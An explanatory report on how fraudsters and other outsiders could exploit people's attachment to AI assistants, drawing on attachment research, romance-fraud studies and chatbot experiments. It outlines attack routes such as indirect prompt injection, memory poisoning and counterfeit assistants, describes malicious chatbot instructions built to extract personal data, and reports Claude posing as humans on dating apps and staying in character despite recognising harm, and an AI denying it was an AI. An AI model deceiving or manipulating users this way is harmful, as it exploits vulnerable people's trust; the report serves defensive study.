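# User attachment to AI assistants as a target for third-party attackers

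## What attachment to an assistant is and who might exploit it

An AI assistant is a conversational system that a person uses repeatedly, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A companion app, such as Replika, offers an assistant whose main purpose is friendship, romance or emotional support. People confide in both, and some become attached, meaning that they seek closeness and comfort from the assistant and are distressed if they lose it. Researchers have mostly studied how this attachment affects users and how the deployer (the company that offers the assistant) uses it. A third-party attacker is anyone else who exploits the relationship, such as a fraudster, a blackmailer, or an intelligence service interested in what a soldier tells a chatbot.

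*Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, warned that hostile states would be drawn to the complaints about work, confessions and intimate photographs that people send to companion apps, and that a malicious app could hide among the many imitations of popular ones. It reported no sign that the leading apps were exploiting anybody.

### Attachment, trust, habit and heavy use

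Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adults. According to the theory, attachment has four signs: the person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort when upset, suffers when it is absent or lost, and draws from it the confidence to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of AI companions show all four, but concedes that the evidence for the last is the most tentative. The first three are enough to identify an attached user.

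A hypothetical case shows how attachment differs from habit, trust and heavy use. A 74-year-old widower lives alone and talks to the same assistant for an hour every night. He gave it a name and chose its voice. Its persistent memory, which stores facts about him for later conversations, includes his wife's name, his quarrel with his daughter and the pills he takes. He is attached to this assistant because he turns to it, and no other, on the anniversary of his wife's death, and because he would grieve if the name and voice disappeared. The nightly conversations alone would show only habit; he also watches the news every evening and would not miss the newsreader. He trusts the assistant to check his pension statement because its sums have been right before, but he would readily give that job to a better program. Long hours of use don't establish attachment either, since a programmer may keep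 an assistant open all day and feel only irritation when it fails.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a scale for such bonds, makes the same distinction. Nearly every emotionally bonded participant in its first study dreaded losing the AI or having their shared memories erased, and this dread differed in kind from the frustration people feel when a tool goes offline.

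Experimental evidence also suggests that attachment can grow independently of enjoyment and usefulness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warmer and more personal and others cooler and more formal, then assigned participants to versions at random. People who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but did not find those versions more helpful. They found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points at the first session, but by only 4 points at the twentieth. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, although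 this took extra time. These effects are mild, and sadness at the end of a chat is much weaker than grief. Still, a few minutes a day were enough to produce some attachment in a general sample, most of whom were not looking for a companion.

### How common it is

Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked the same participants how they already used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product built for companionship.

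In the United States, 27% of adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, according to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). This is a broad category that includes using a chatbot for fun. Within this group, a fifth use AI when they feel lonely, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and 24%, or roughly 6% of all online adults, would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. None of these questions measures attachment as psychologists define it, but the British and American answers both suggest that a single-digit percentage of adults are attached, which amounts to millions of people in each country.

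More people confide in AI than become attached to it, so an attacker who wants secrets has more potential targets than one who relies on attachment. In the Elon University poll, 39% of these users had told AI things they would not tell other people, although only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a study of 1,131 active users of the companion app Character.AI. Most participants had shared sensitive information with their companion, and those who lacked a social support system were more likely to use it for emotional support than for entertainment or work.

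The widower is unusual for his age, since only 14% of online Americans aged 65 or over use AI in these ways, compared with 38% of those aged 30 to 49. But he may still be more exposed than younger users. De Freitas offers a plausible hypothesis that older people who have lost family or pets have fewer others to look after, and so may respond more strongly when an assistant appears to need them.

### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2026

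Separation distress is clearest when a deployer removes or changes an assistant. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for all users. Companions that had reciprocated users' advances now bluntly changed the subject.

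De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks around the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose only from 24 to 60. The researchers found no comparable swing in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update that June. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let users who had signed up before February restore the old version.

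Angry customers also post a great deal, so the numbers alone do not prove grief. A separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed and to rate their disappointment and their mourning, each out of 100. They expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika (75) than at losing a favourite app. But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47), though less than a pet (75). The respondents came from Replika's official forum and chat server, so they were probably among its most devoted users, and they were predicting their feelings rather than reporting them.

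The second case involved GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that served as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Wu counted 61,846 original posts under the protest hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026.

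Not all of that was attachment. OpenAI explained the August reversal by saying that some subscribers needed time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's "conversational style and warmth". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of Lai's categories, and the posts came from just 381 accounts, whose owners were writing for an audience. De Freitas reports that the Replika change produced stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5, and that ChatGPT users in general rank the assistant below all their human relationships. Some people are therefore strongly attached to a general-purpose assistant, but they are a small minority. In one extreme case, Semafor's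 *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. With a therapist's help, she is trying to cut her time with it from fifteen hours a day to eight.

In both cases the deployer caused the loss, and no outsider demanded anything. But attached users went to some trouble to get their assistant back, which suggests that someone who could withhold it would have leverage over them. It is unknown whether they would also have paid a criminal.

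The cases also give mixed evidence on how easily an attacker could impersonate an assistant. Lai recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". People who notice a substitution that quickly might be hard to fool with a fake. But changes in an assistant's manner have become ordinary. Wu notes that from September 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. If the widower's assistant sounds odd one night, he has good reason to blame an update rather than an impostor.

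### What an outsider could gain

An attacker can gain three powers over such a relationship: reading what the user has confided, speaking as the assistant, and withholding or destroying the assistant. Speaking as the assistant means using its persona, which is the name, character, voice and style by which the user recognises it. An attacker can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a thief with the widower's transcripts knows about the quarrel with his daughter but cannot talk to him in the familiar voice, which a good imitator could do without reading the transcripts.

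A message can harm the victim just by being read. To get money or a password from the widower, though, an attacker has to reach him, make him believe the message, and make a request that he carries out. Attachment plainly helps with the first step, since he opens the conversation himself every night, and it probably helps with the second. Whether it helps with the third is doubtful, because that step requires exploitable trust, meaning trust strong enough that a person carries out a request because of who makes it. A man can love his assistant and still call his daughter before he moves his savings. The nearest human precedent is romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build affection over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. There, the same criminal builds the affection and makes the request, whereas an attacker who hijacks an assistant has to exploit affection that someone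 else's product created.

Four routes run through the real assistant or its records:

- In an account takeover, the attacker gets in with a stolen password, a session token (the small file that keeps a browser logged in) or the user's own device, and can gain all three powers at once.
- Theft of conversations, from the deployer's servers or from a computer infected with an infostealer (malware that copies passwords, session tokens and files), gives the power to read.
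- Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or email that the assistant reads, so that the outsider's message reaches the user in the assistant's own voice.
- Memory poisoning causes the assistant to store false entries about the user, which can colour its replies long after the attacker has gone.

Two more do without the real assistant:

- A cloned voice lets a caller sound like the assistant over the telephone.
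- A counterfeit assistant is an app, account or caller that falsely presents itself as the one the user already knows.

Manipulation by the deployer is a different problem from attack by a third party. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, including guilt appeals and role-played restraint. These companies aim to prolong use, they are identifiable, and a regulator can order them to stop. The deployer is normally the user's best protection against an outside attacker. The distinction is less clear when criminals or spies build the app themselves, because they are then both deployer and attacker. Manipulation by a deployer may also make a later attack easier, since a user who has learned to respond whenever the assistant appears hurt or needy may respond the same way when an attacker is supplying the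 words. De Freitas predicts that stronger attachment will make such appeals more effective, but this hypothesis has yet to be tested.

Security researchers have only begun to study this subject. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and identified 489 separate companion apps. One of the researchers then used 30 of them, from sign-up through a scripted nine-message chat to deleting the account. These apps hold a lot of data worth stealing. The team could find privacy policies for 27 of them, and 19 of those policies stated that the app collects users' interactions with their companions. Seven apps asked about sexual and romantic interests, and the Google store listings for three disclosed that they do not encrypt user data. Three also let users upload recordings to give a companion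 a cloned voice. The team did not test the security of the servers behind the apps, so these counts show what a thief could want but give little indication of how hard it would be to get.

The threat model that Brigham and colleagues use covers harm that the apps do to their users and harm that malicious users do to other people, for instance by building a companion from someone's photographs without consent. It does not cover an outsider who attacks the user through the companion. The researchers leave to future work how weaknesses in the underlying models combine with features such as persistent relationships. They also exclude general-purpose chatbots, where most of the companionship that Kirk and colleagues recorded takes place, so the survey does not cover the widower's assistant if it is an ordinary ChatGPT account to which he has given a name.

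## How romance fraud turns affection into payments

In romance fraud, a criminal fakes an online romance to take the victim's money. In the older of its two main forms, the supposed lover claims to be in trouble and asks for help with a plane fare or a hospital bill. In the newer form, romance-baiting, the supposed lover claims to be rich and offers to show the victim how to invest. Romance-baiting is the closer precedent for attacks through AI assistants, because people ask assistants for advice but know they have no travel or medical bills.

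### Seven stages of a faked courtship

In *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) worked out the stages of the older form of romance fraud from interviews with twenty people, typically lasting three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt like victims. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

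The fraud begins with a victim who hopes to find an ideal partner. In the second stage, the fraudster poses as that partner, using a stolen photograph and an invented life story. Fraudsters often posed to women as a widowed officer or businessman with a child, and to heterosexual men as a student or nurse short of money.

The third stage, grooming, largely determines whether the victim will pay. The fraudster claims to be abroad, which explains why the couple cannot meet and gives the correspondence time to deepen. Victims confided things they had never told earlier partners. Messages came on a schedule, often with chats in the morning and evening, and victims reread them in between. One woman, who talked to the fraudster for two hours every night, said "you live for that email". Towards the end of this stage, the fraudster may ask for a present to test whether the victim will comply.

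In the fourth stage, the sting, the fraudster asks for money. Most of the fraudsters in Whitty's study asked for a small sum first and then for larger ones, because people who have granted one request tend to grant the next to stay consistent. Others began by claiming a crisis, which leaves the victim no time to check. One woman sent more than £90,000 over one weekend, after about a month of grooming with no earlier requests. If a victim refuses, the fraudster goes back to grooming and tries again later.

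In the fifth stage, the fraudster keeps asking for money, citing new emergencies or requesting a stream of smaller payments. If the victim refuses, the fraudster may ask for a deliberately excessive sum and then a more moderate one. One man's supposed girlfriend asked for about £2,000 for an air fare. He sent half, and she said she could find the rest. In the sixth stage, which occurred in only a few cases, the fraudster persuaded a victim who had run out of money to perform sexually in front of a webcam, and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. In the seventh stage, the victim is defrauded again, often through an email from supposed West African police who claim to have caught the culprit and offer to return the money for a fee.

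Fraudsters also invented supporting characters such as lawyers and diplomats, and some victims grew fond of these too. A woman Whitty calls Jane kept paying partly because of her friendship with "Jim", the diplomat in the story, and still missed him afterwards. Someone who controlled an assistant might similarly exploit a user's affection for it by having it recommend a human "adviser" who then asks for money.

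Twenty interviews cannot show how often each stage occurs, and many victims never come forward. Even so, Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues found that the model was the dominant framework when they reviewed research from 2000 to 2021 in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, though they also pointed out limitations.

### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting scams carry out this courtship on an industrial scale. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialist posts, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. For safety, the interviewers took detailed notes instead of making recordings.

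The researchers divide the fraud into three stages. The Hook is the first contact, often a text supposedly sent to a wrong number. The Line is the weeks or months of daily conversation that build trust, and corresponds to Whitty's grooming stage. In the Sinker, the victim puts money into a fake trading platform, sees invented profits, and can often withdraw a little, which makes the platform seem real. The victim then deposits larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw them, the scammers demand fees or freeze the account. One worker said that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200.

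Because the Line takes so much labour, workers filter their targets early. A Malaysian trafficking victim said workers had to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then looked for people who had money and seemed easy to manipulate because they were lonely, replied eagerly and asked few awkward questions. Workers dropped anyone who was poor, slow to answer or persistently doubtful. An attacker who read the widower's conversations with his assistant would learn most of this without having to ask him.

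In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled the Hook and the Line. The other 13% ran the Sinker, along with management, money laundering and the technical systems. The 87% figure may not hold elsewhere, but the reasons for it are general. Every target needs daily attention, and scripts let gangs put inexperienced people to work quickly.

Once a low-level worker has won a victim's trust, the worker must pass the victim to senior staff. This last stage is short, and a clumsy reply can waste weeks of preparation. Senior staff have to judge the victim's mood and answer objections on the spot, while the fake platform has to show convincing transactions.

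This handover is the part of romance fraud most like the hijacking of an assistant. The gang both builds the affection and exploits it, but the person who asks victims for money is usually not the one who courted them. Victims pay anyway, so a newcomer can evidently take over a relationship that somebody else built. The specialist has a large advantage over a hijacker, though. Nobody has prepared the widower to expect financial offers from his assistant, whereas the specialist's colleagues have spent weeks preparing the conversation for this purpose and have already made wealth and investing part of the persona's story.

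### Who pays, and how much

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $929 million in romance losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 38% from $672 million in 2024. The category also includes calls in which a scammer imitates a relative in distress. Most romance-baiting losses are probably counted instead as cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion. Some of those cases began with an advertisement or an investment group rather than a courtship, so the total for romance-baiting alone is unknown.

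Romance fraud losses that consumers reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rose 22% in 2025 (FTC, 2026). The FTC's announcement gives the total as $1.48 million, almost certainly a misprint for $1.48 billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports that losses in the FTC's data exceeded $1.16 billion in the first nine months alone. The FBI and FTC totals may overlap, so adding them could count some losses twice.

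A few very large losses, some of them people's savings, account for much of the money. In the FTC data for the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people lost a total of $398 million. The average loss was roughly $35,500, while the median was $2,218.

Older people lose the most. Those aged 60 or over made 44% of the romance complaints to the FBI and suffered 63% of the losses, an average of about $57,000 each. They may not be easier to deceive, since they also tend to have more savings and the gangs select for money. According to Whitty, people of all ages fall victim, and men are as likely to do so as women. She singles out one trait, a tendency to idealise romantic partners. However, Lazarus and colleagues found that research on victims used data only from the Global North and Malaysia.

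These findings don't show whether people who idealise a lover also idealise an assistant. The widower's age and solitude resemble those of the victim group with the largest losses, but he is not looking for a partner.

### Why victims resist warnings

Most of Whitty's interviewees were told by a friend or relative at some point that they were being duped, but dismissed the warning. Many were careful enough to ask the fraudsters for evidence, and received boarding passes and letters on forged official letterheads. One woman asked why an American general would fly out of Iraq on a Nigerian airline, which reminded her of a well-known email fraud. The fraudster responded by adding a Nigerian ambassador to the story.

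Whitty explains this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. People can relieve it by explaining away one of the beliefs, and her interviewees did this with the warnings. The money they had already spent gave them another reason to go on. So did near misses, in which the lover supposedly had a ticket and was on the way to the airport when an emergency stopped the trip. Whitty compares these to a slot machine that stops one symbol short of a win.

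Knowing about romance fraud gave only weak protection. One man broke off contact after two weeks, when a supposed partner on a business trip to Nigeria asked for money. When he was interviewed, another fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania, was still deceiving him. This fraudster had waited more than a year before asking for anything, which the man took as a sign of sincerity.

Whitty reports that even after law enforcement told victims about the fraud, most went back to the same fraudster or fell for a new one. Some fraudsters confessed, claimed that they had fallen in love with the victim during the scam, and later asked for more money.

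The FBI has had better results with victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 its agents contacted 3,780 of them, 78% of whom did not know they were being cheated, and the bureau estimates that this saved them about $226 million. It also referred 38 people for suicide intervention. These victims may have accepted the news more easily because many had to give up only an investment, not a romantic relationship. The bureau has an interest in a high estimate of the savings, but its figures are some evidence that a specific warning from an authority can work before the money is gone.

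For a romance victim, accepting the warning means losing both the money and the relationship. *Do you love me*, an article on victims' psychological characteristics, calls this a "double hit" and cites research by Whitty and Buchanan in which some victims found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. They grieved for a lover who had never existed. The Replika users who expected to mourn their companions knew all along that they were not talking to a human, so grief evidently does not depend on believing that the companion is one.

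### How fraudsters use language models

Fraudsters now use AI assistants in their work. Gressel and colleagues asked about AI use in 34 of their insider interviews, from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 people reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in drafts to make them sound fluent or upper-class, translated messages in both directions, and had the model write replies from the chat history. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. A minority of operations were also trying out automated greetings, or letting one worker hold several conversations at once, but nobody described a gang that had automated the whole Line. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API, the interface that lets software send it requests.

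Human fraudsters also used machine help in a network that OpenAI shut down. According to OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), the accounts appeared to originate in Cambodia and used ChatGPT mainly to translate chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. The fraudsters posed as young women and commented on the posts of men over 40, often doctors or other medical workers, with a marked preference for golfers. Within days they suggested moving to a more private messaging app. They then expressed affection and boasted about profits they said a relative in finance had helped them make. Many attempts failed. Some men called out the scam or told the sender to go away, and some public comments drew no response. Other conversations mentioned transfers of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

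Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that, by April 2026, had built more than 20 dating apps with the help of Anthropic's model, Claude, and then used Claude to pose as people on them. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

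About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers the studio hired to do what a language model could not, such as appear on live video or follow a user back on social media. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies at a time for these workers to tap. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few cases, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

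The studio earned money from the courtship itself, since users had a limited quota of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins, so it had no need for a sting. The typical user may therefore have lost far less than a romance-baiting victim, though Anthropic does not estimate the losses. The case shows that a business can now automate most of the work that the Myanmar division gave to 87% of its staff, but not that AI can carry out a Sinker. Gressel and colleagues also compared how well a model and a human build trust, and that experiment belongs with the other evidence on compliance.

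### What a hijacker would inherit

The table compares a romance-baiting gang with an attacker who has taken over the widower's account and can read his conversations and speak as his assistant. An attacker who had stolen only the transcripts would gain little beyond what the filtering row describes.

| Stage | What a fraudster must build | What a hijacker inherits | What a hijacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
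| Hook: contact | Messages to large numbers of strangers, most of whom ignore them | A user who starts the conversation himself | A way to tell which stolen accounts belong to attached users |
| Hook: filtering | Early chats that draw out the target's job, savings and loneliness | Much of this, in saved chats and persistent memory | Reliable knowledge of how much money he has |
| Line: persona | A believable life story, photographs and excuses about video calls | A name, voice and character that he chose | The ability to imitate its manner, if the attacker writes the messages |
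| Line: trust | Daily conversation for weeks or months | An established habit, affection and perhaps a record of good advice | Any sign that he would act on an unusual request |
| Sinker: first payment | A crisis or investment that fits the persona's story | A listener who is used to taking advice | A plausible reason for an assistant to raise the subject |
| Sinker: further payments | New emergencies or false profits | Nothing | Secure access, since he or the deployer can lock the attacker out |

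The hijacker saves the most labour in the middle rows, because the product has already completed the Line. In the last two rows, the hijacker has little advantage over other fraudsters, and gangs reserve that part of the job for their most skilled people.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Romance fraud victims usually pay because they expect a future with the fraudster. According to Whitty, most wanted the relationship rather than a profit. Many had pictured the first meeting, and a few had organised family events to introduce the lover. The widower knows that his assistant is a program he will never meet, so a hijacker cannot use the promise of a meeting, which kept many of Whitty's interviewees paying. But a hijacker also avoids the fraudster's most awkward problem, requests to meet or talk on video, because nobody expects an assistant to do either. The dating-app studio had to hire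 people to handle those requests.

An attacker could instead exploit the user's fear of losing what they already have. Some fraudsters in Whitty's study threatened to end the relationship if the victim did not pay, and one woman sent money after a quarrel and a reconciliation. An attacker could similarly demand payment to keep an assistant's memories or restore its old voice. Deployers charge subscriptions and withdraw models, so such a demand might not look strange.

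An assistant would look strange asking for money for itself, though, because it has no hospital bills or child at university to pay for. This rules out most of the stories that Whitty collected, but not romance-baiting, in which the persona never appears to need the victim's money. The widower already lets his assistant check his pension statement, so a recommendation to move savings into a particular fund would be less out of character for it than for a stranger who had texted him by mistake. But an attacker who used this route would be exploiting his trust in the assistant's calculations more than his attachment to it.

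Warnings may also work better than they do in romance fraud. A romance fraud victim who accepts the truth loses the relationship. If the widower learns that an intruder wrote last night's messages, he can change his password and have his assistant back, so he has less reason to explain the warning away. This is only an inference, and he might instead keep quiet for fear that his daughter would make him give the assistant up.

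The economics are a stronger reason to doubt that ordinary fraudsters will take up hijacking. Its main benefit is a victim who is already attached, and fraudsters can now create that attachment cheaply. In 2025 insiders thought that trafficked workers cost less than automation, but a year later a single studio was running thousands of AI personas at once. A gang that wants any lonely person with savings can create the bond itself, design the persona around the eventual request, and avoid the risk that a deployer will shut it out halfway through. Breaking into an existing relationship makes more sense if access costs almost nothing, for instance because the gang has already bought the password in a batch, or if the attacker wants one particular person who never answers strangers but talks to an assistant every night.

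## What experiments show about trust in chatbots and compliance

Experiments offer some evidence on whether users who are attached to an assistant would do what it asked if an attacker hijacked it. Researchers measure attachment by how distressed people are when contact ends, trust by questionnaires about the other party's goodwill and reliability, and compliance by whether people carry out a request.

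Experiments on compliance with machines began before language models could hold a conversation. Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it into a university dormitory, and Aroyo and colleagues tested whether a robot could get people to disclose sensitive information and to gamble. In both experiments, some people complied with a robot they had only just met, so people evidently can comply with a machine without being attached to it. Newer experiments with chatbots come closer to testing whether attachment makes people comply more.

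### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also ran an experiment in which chat partners deliberately befriended participants and then made a request. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks, used four in a pilot, and enrolled 32 in the main study, of whom ten withdrew. The remaining 22, from 12 countries, texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers described the project as a study of how people form relationships online and revealed only at the end that one partner was an AI.

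Both partners worked from a seven-day agenda based on scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The AI partner combined two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that made it text like a person. The software split long replies into bursts, added typos and delays, kept the AI offline at night, and sent a friendly message when a participant went quiet. On the fourth day, the AI claimed to be ill to draw sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh, it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human partner also recommended an app on the last day.

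Participants then rated each partner on several trust scales. They rated the AI higher on emotional trust, meaning whether they could confide in the partner and expect sympathy (p = 0.004), and on felt connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = 0.076). Someone deciding whether to hand over money would presumably care about reliability at least as much as emotional trust or connection.

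The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. In a group of 22, that is ten people compared with four.

### How much ten against four can prove

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test. The same 22 people received both requests, so the evidence for a difference comes from those who granted only one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But if just one of those four refused the AI, the split would be seven to one, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

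The withdrawals may have raised the percentages. According to Gressel and colleagues, people left because of limited time or interest, not because of any harm. But people who lose interest in chatting to strangers are probably also less likely to install an app for them. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the AI's rate would have been 31% and the humans' about 13%. The AI would still be ahead, since the withdrawals affect both rates.

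Other differences between the human partners and the AI could explain the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as part of their job. A professional fraudster might have done better. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, so they may have trusted it more because it gave them more attention. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier. Some people may have preferred the second app, or found it easier to refuse a game than to refuse a friend who wanted feedback.

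The setting probably raised compliance with both partners, because they introduced themselves as members of the study team, and people who have agreed to take part in research tend to do what the researchers ask. Installing a harmless app is also a far smaller sacrifice than sending money to a fake investment platform, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the app because they could not ethically simulate a theft.

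The most important difference from the widower's case is that participants believed both partners were human. One briefly suspected the AI, asked about it, and accepted its denial, then wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants guessed correctly which it was. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can do a fraudster's work while posing as a person, but much weaker evidence about how users respond to requests from what they know is an AI. It also compares only the averages for the two partners. Gressel and colleagues do not report whether the ten people who installed the AI's app were those who trusted it most, so the link between trust and compliance is still an inference.

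### Getting people to talk about themselves

In a larger trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, participants knew they were talking to a machine. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of twelve chatbots, each of which paired one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions, and analysed 502 conversations. Participants chose their own topics. The researchers told them only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

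The first set of instructions produced an ordinary chatbot. The other three were designed to collect personal information in different ways. The direct version asked for it openly in every exchange. The user-benefit version answered the person's question before asking for anything. The reciprocal version also answered first, and it responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted what the person said without judgement, and promised confidentiality.

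All three malicious versions collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbot, to which most people disclosed almost nothing. The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most, in similar amounts. The reciprocal version collected less than those two, but participants rated it as less of a privacy risk than either and trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot.

Participants also gave the reciprocal version more truthful answers than they gave the direct and user-benefit versions. The researchers checked some participants' statements against details the recruitment company already held and confirmed 40 cases of false information: 16 given to the direct version, 17 to the user-benefit version, four to the reciprocal version and three to the ordinary chatbot. The direct version yields more data, but some of it is useless because it is false. An attacker who intends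 to impersonate someone or guess their security answers would have good reason to prefer the reciprocal version's sympathetic approach.

The reciprocal version succeeded even though it requested personal information in a similar share of conversations to the other two malicious versions. Its questions followed from what the person had just said, while the other versions often changed the subject. For example, when one participant wanted advice about leaving a job with awkward colleagues and poor pay, the user-benefit version asked for a name and age. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version, but reported none with the reciprocal version. A few did find its stories false or unnecessary, because they knew that a chatbot had no such experiences.

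For comparison, the researchers invited people to fill in a form with personal details in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of them disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of participants who talked to a malicious chatbot. Most of what they disclosed was fairly ordinary. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health conditions and income less often. The trial shows that a chatbot can quickly build a profile of a stranger, but it does not show that a chatbot can obtain a password.

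In this threat model the criminal builds and publishes the chatbot, so it is more like a counterfeit assistant than a hijacked one. However, the malicious versions differed from the ordinary one only in their written instructions. An outsider who could change the instructions given to the widower's assistant might make it behave the same way, and could use it to find out how much money he has.

Each of these conversations took place in a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot, so none of this required attachment. Longer studies suggest that disclosure grows with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. In all three groups, participants felt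 closer to the AI with each session and revealed more personal details to it. The number of details rose fastest in the group whose AI had a memory. Akbulut and colleagues do not claim that closeness caused disclosure, or the reverse.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, averaged across the warm and cold versions of the chatbot. Warmth added about 2.5 points. Regularly discussing personal matters seems to make more difference than the chatbot's warmth. In the first week, people who talked about their own lives scored 4 points higher than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week they scored 9 points higher.

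### Slow influence and direct appeals

An attacker who can speak as the assistant might drop hints for weeks instead of making one suspicious request. The best available test of this approach, which concerned political opinions, found little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. They paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot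 that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hints shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues later treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. By that measure, the open conversation moved 21% of people to the intended side. The hints moved about 1%, an effect that could easily be zero.

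The hints failed partly because they were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations with the group it was supposed to persuade, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. This was so even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. But the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the message, and those whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more hints without changing their minds more. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

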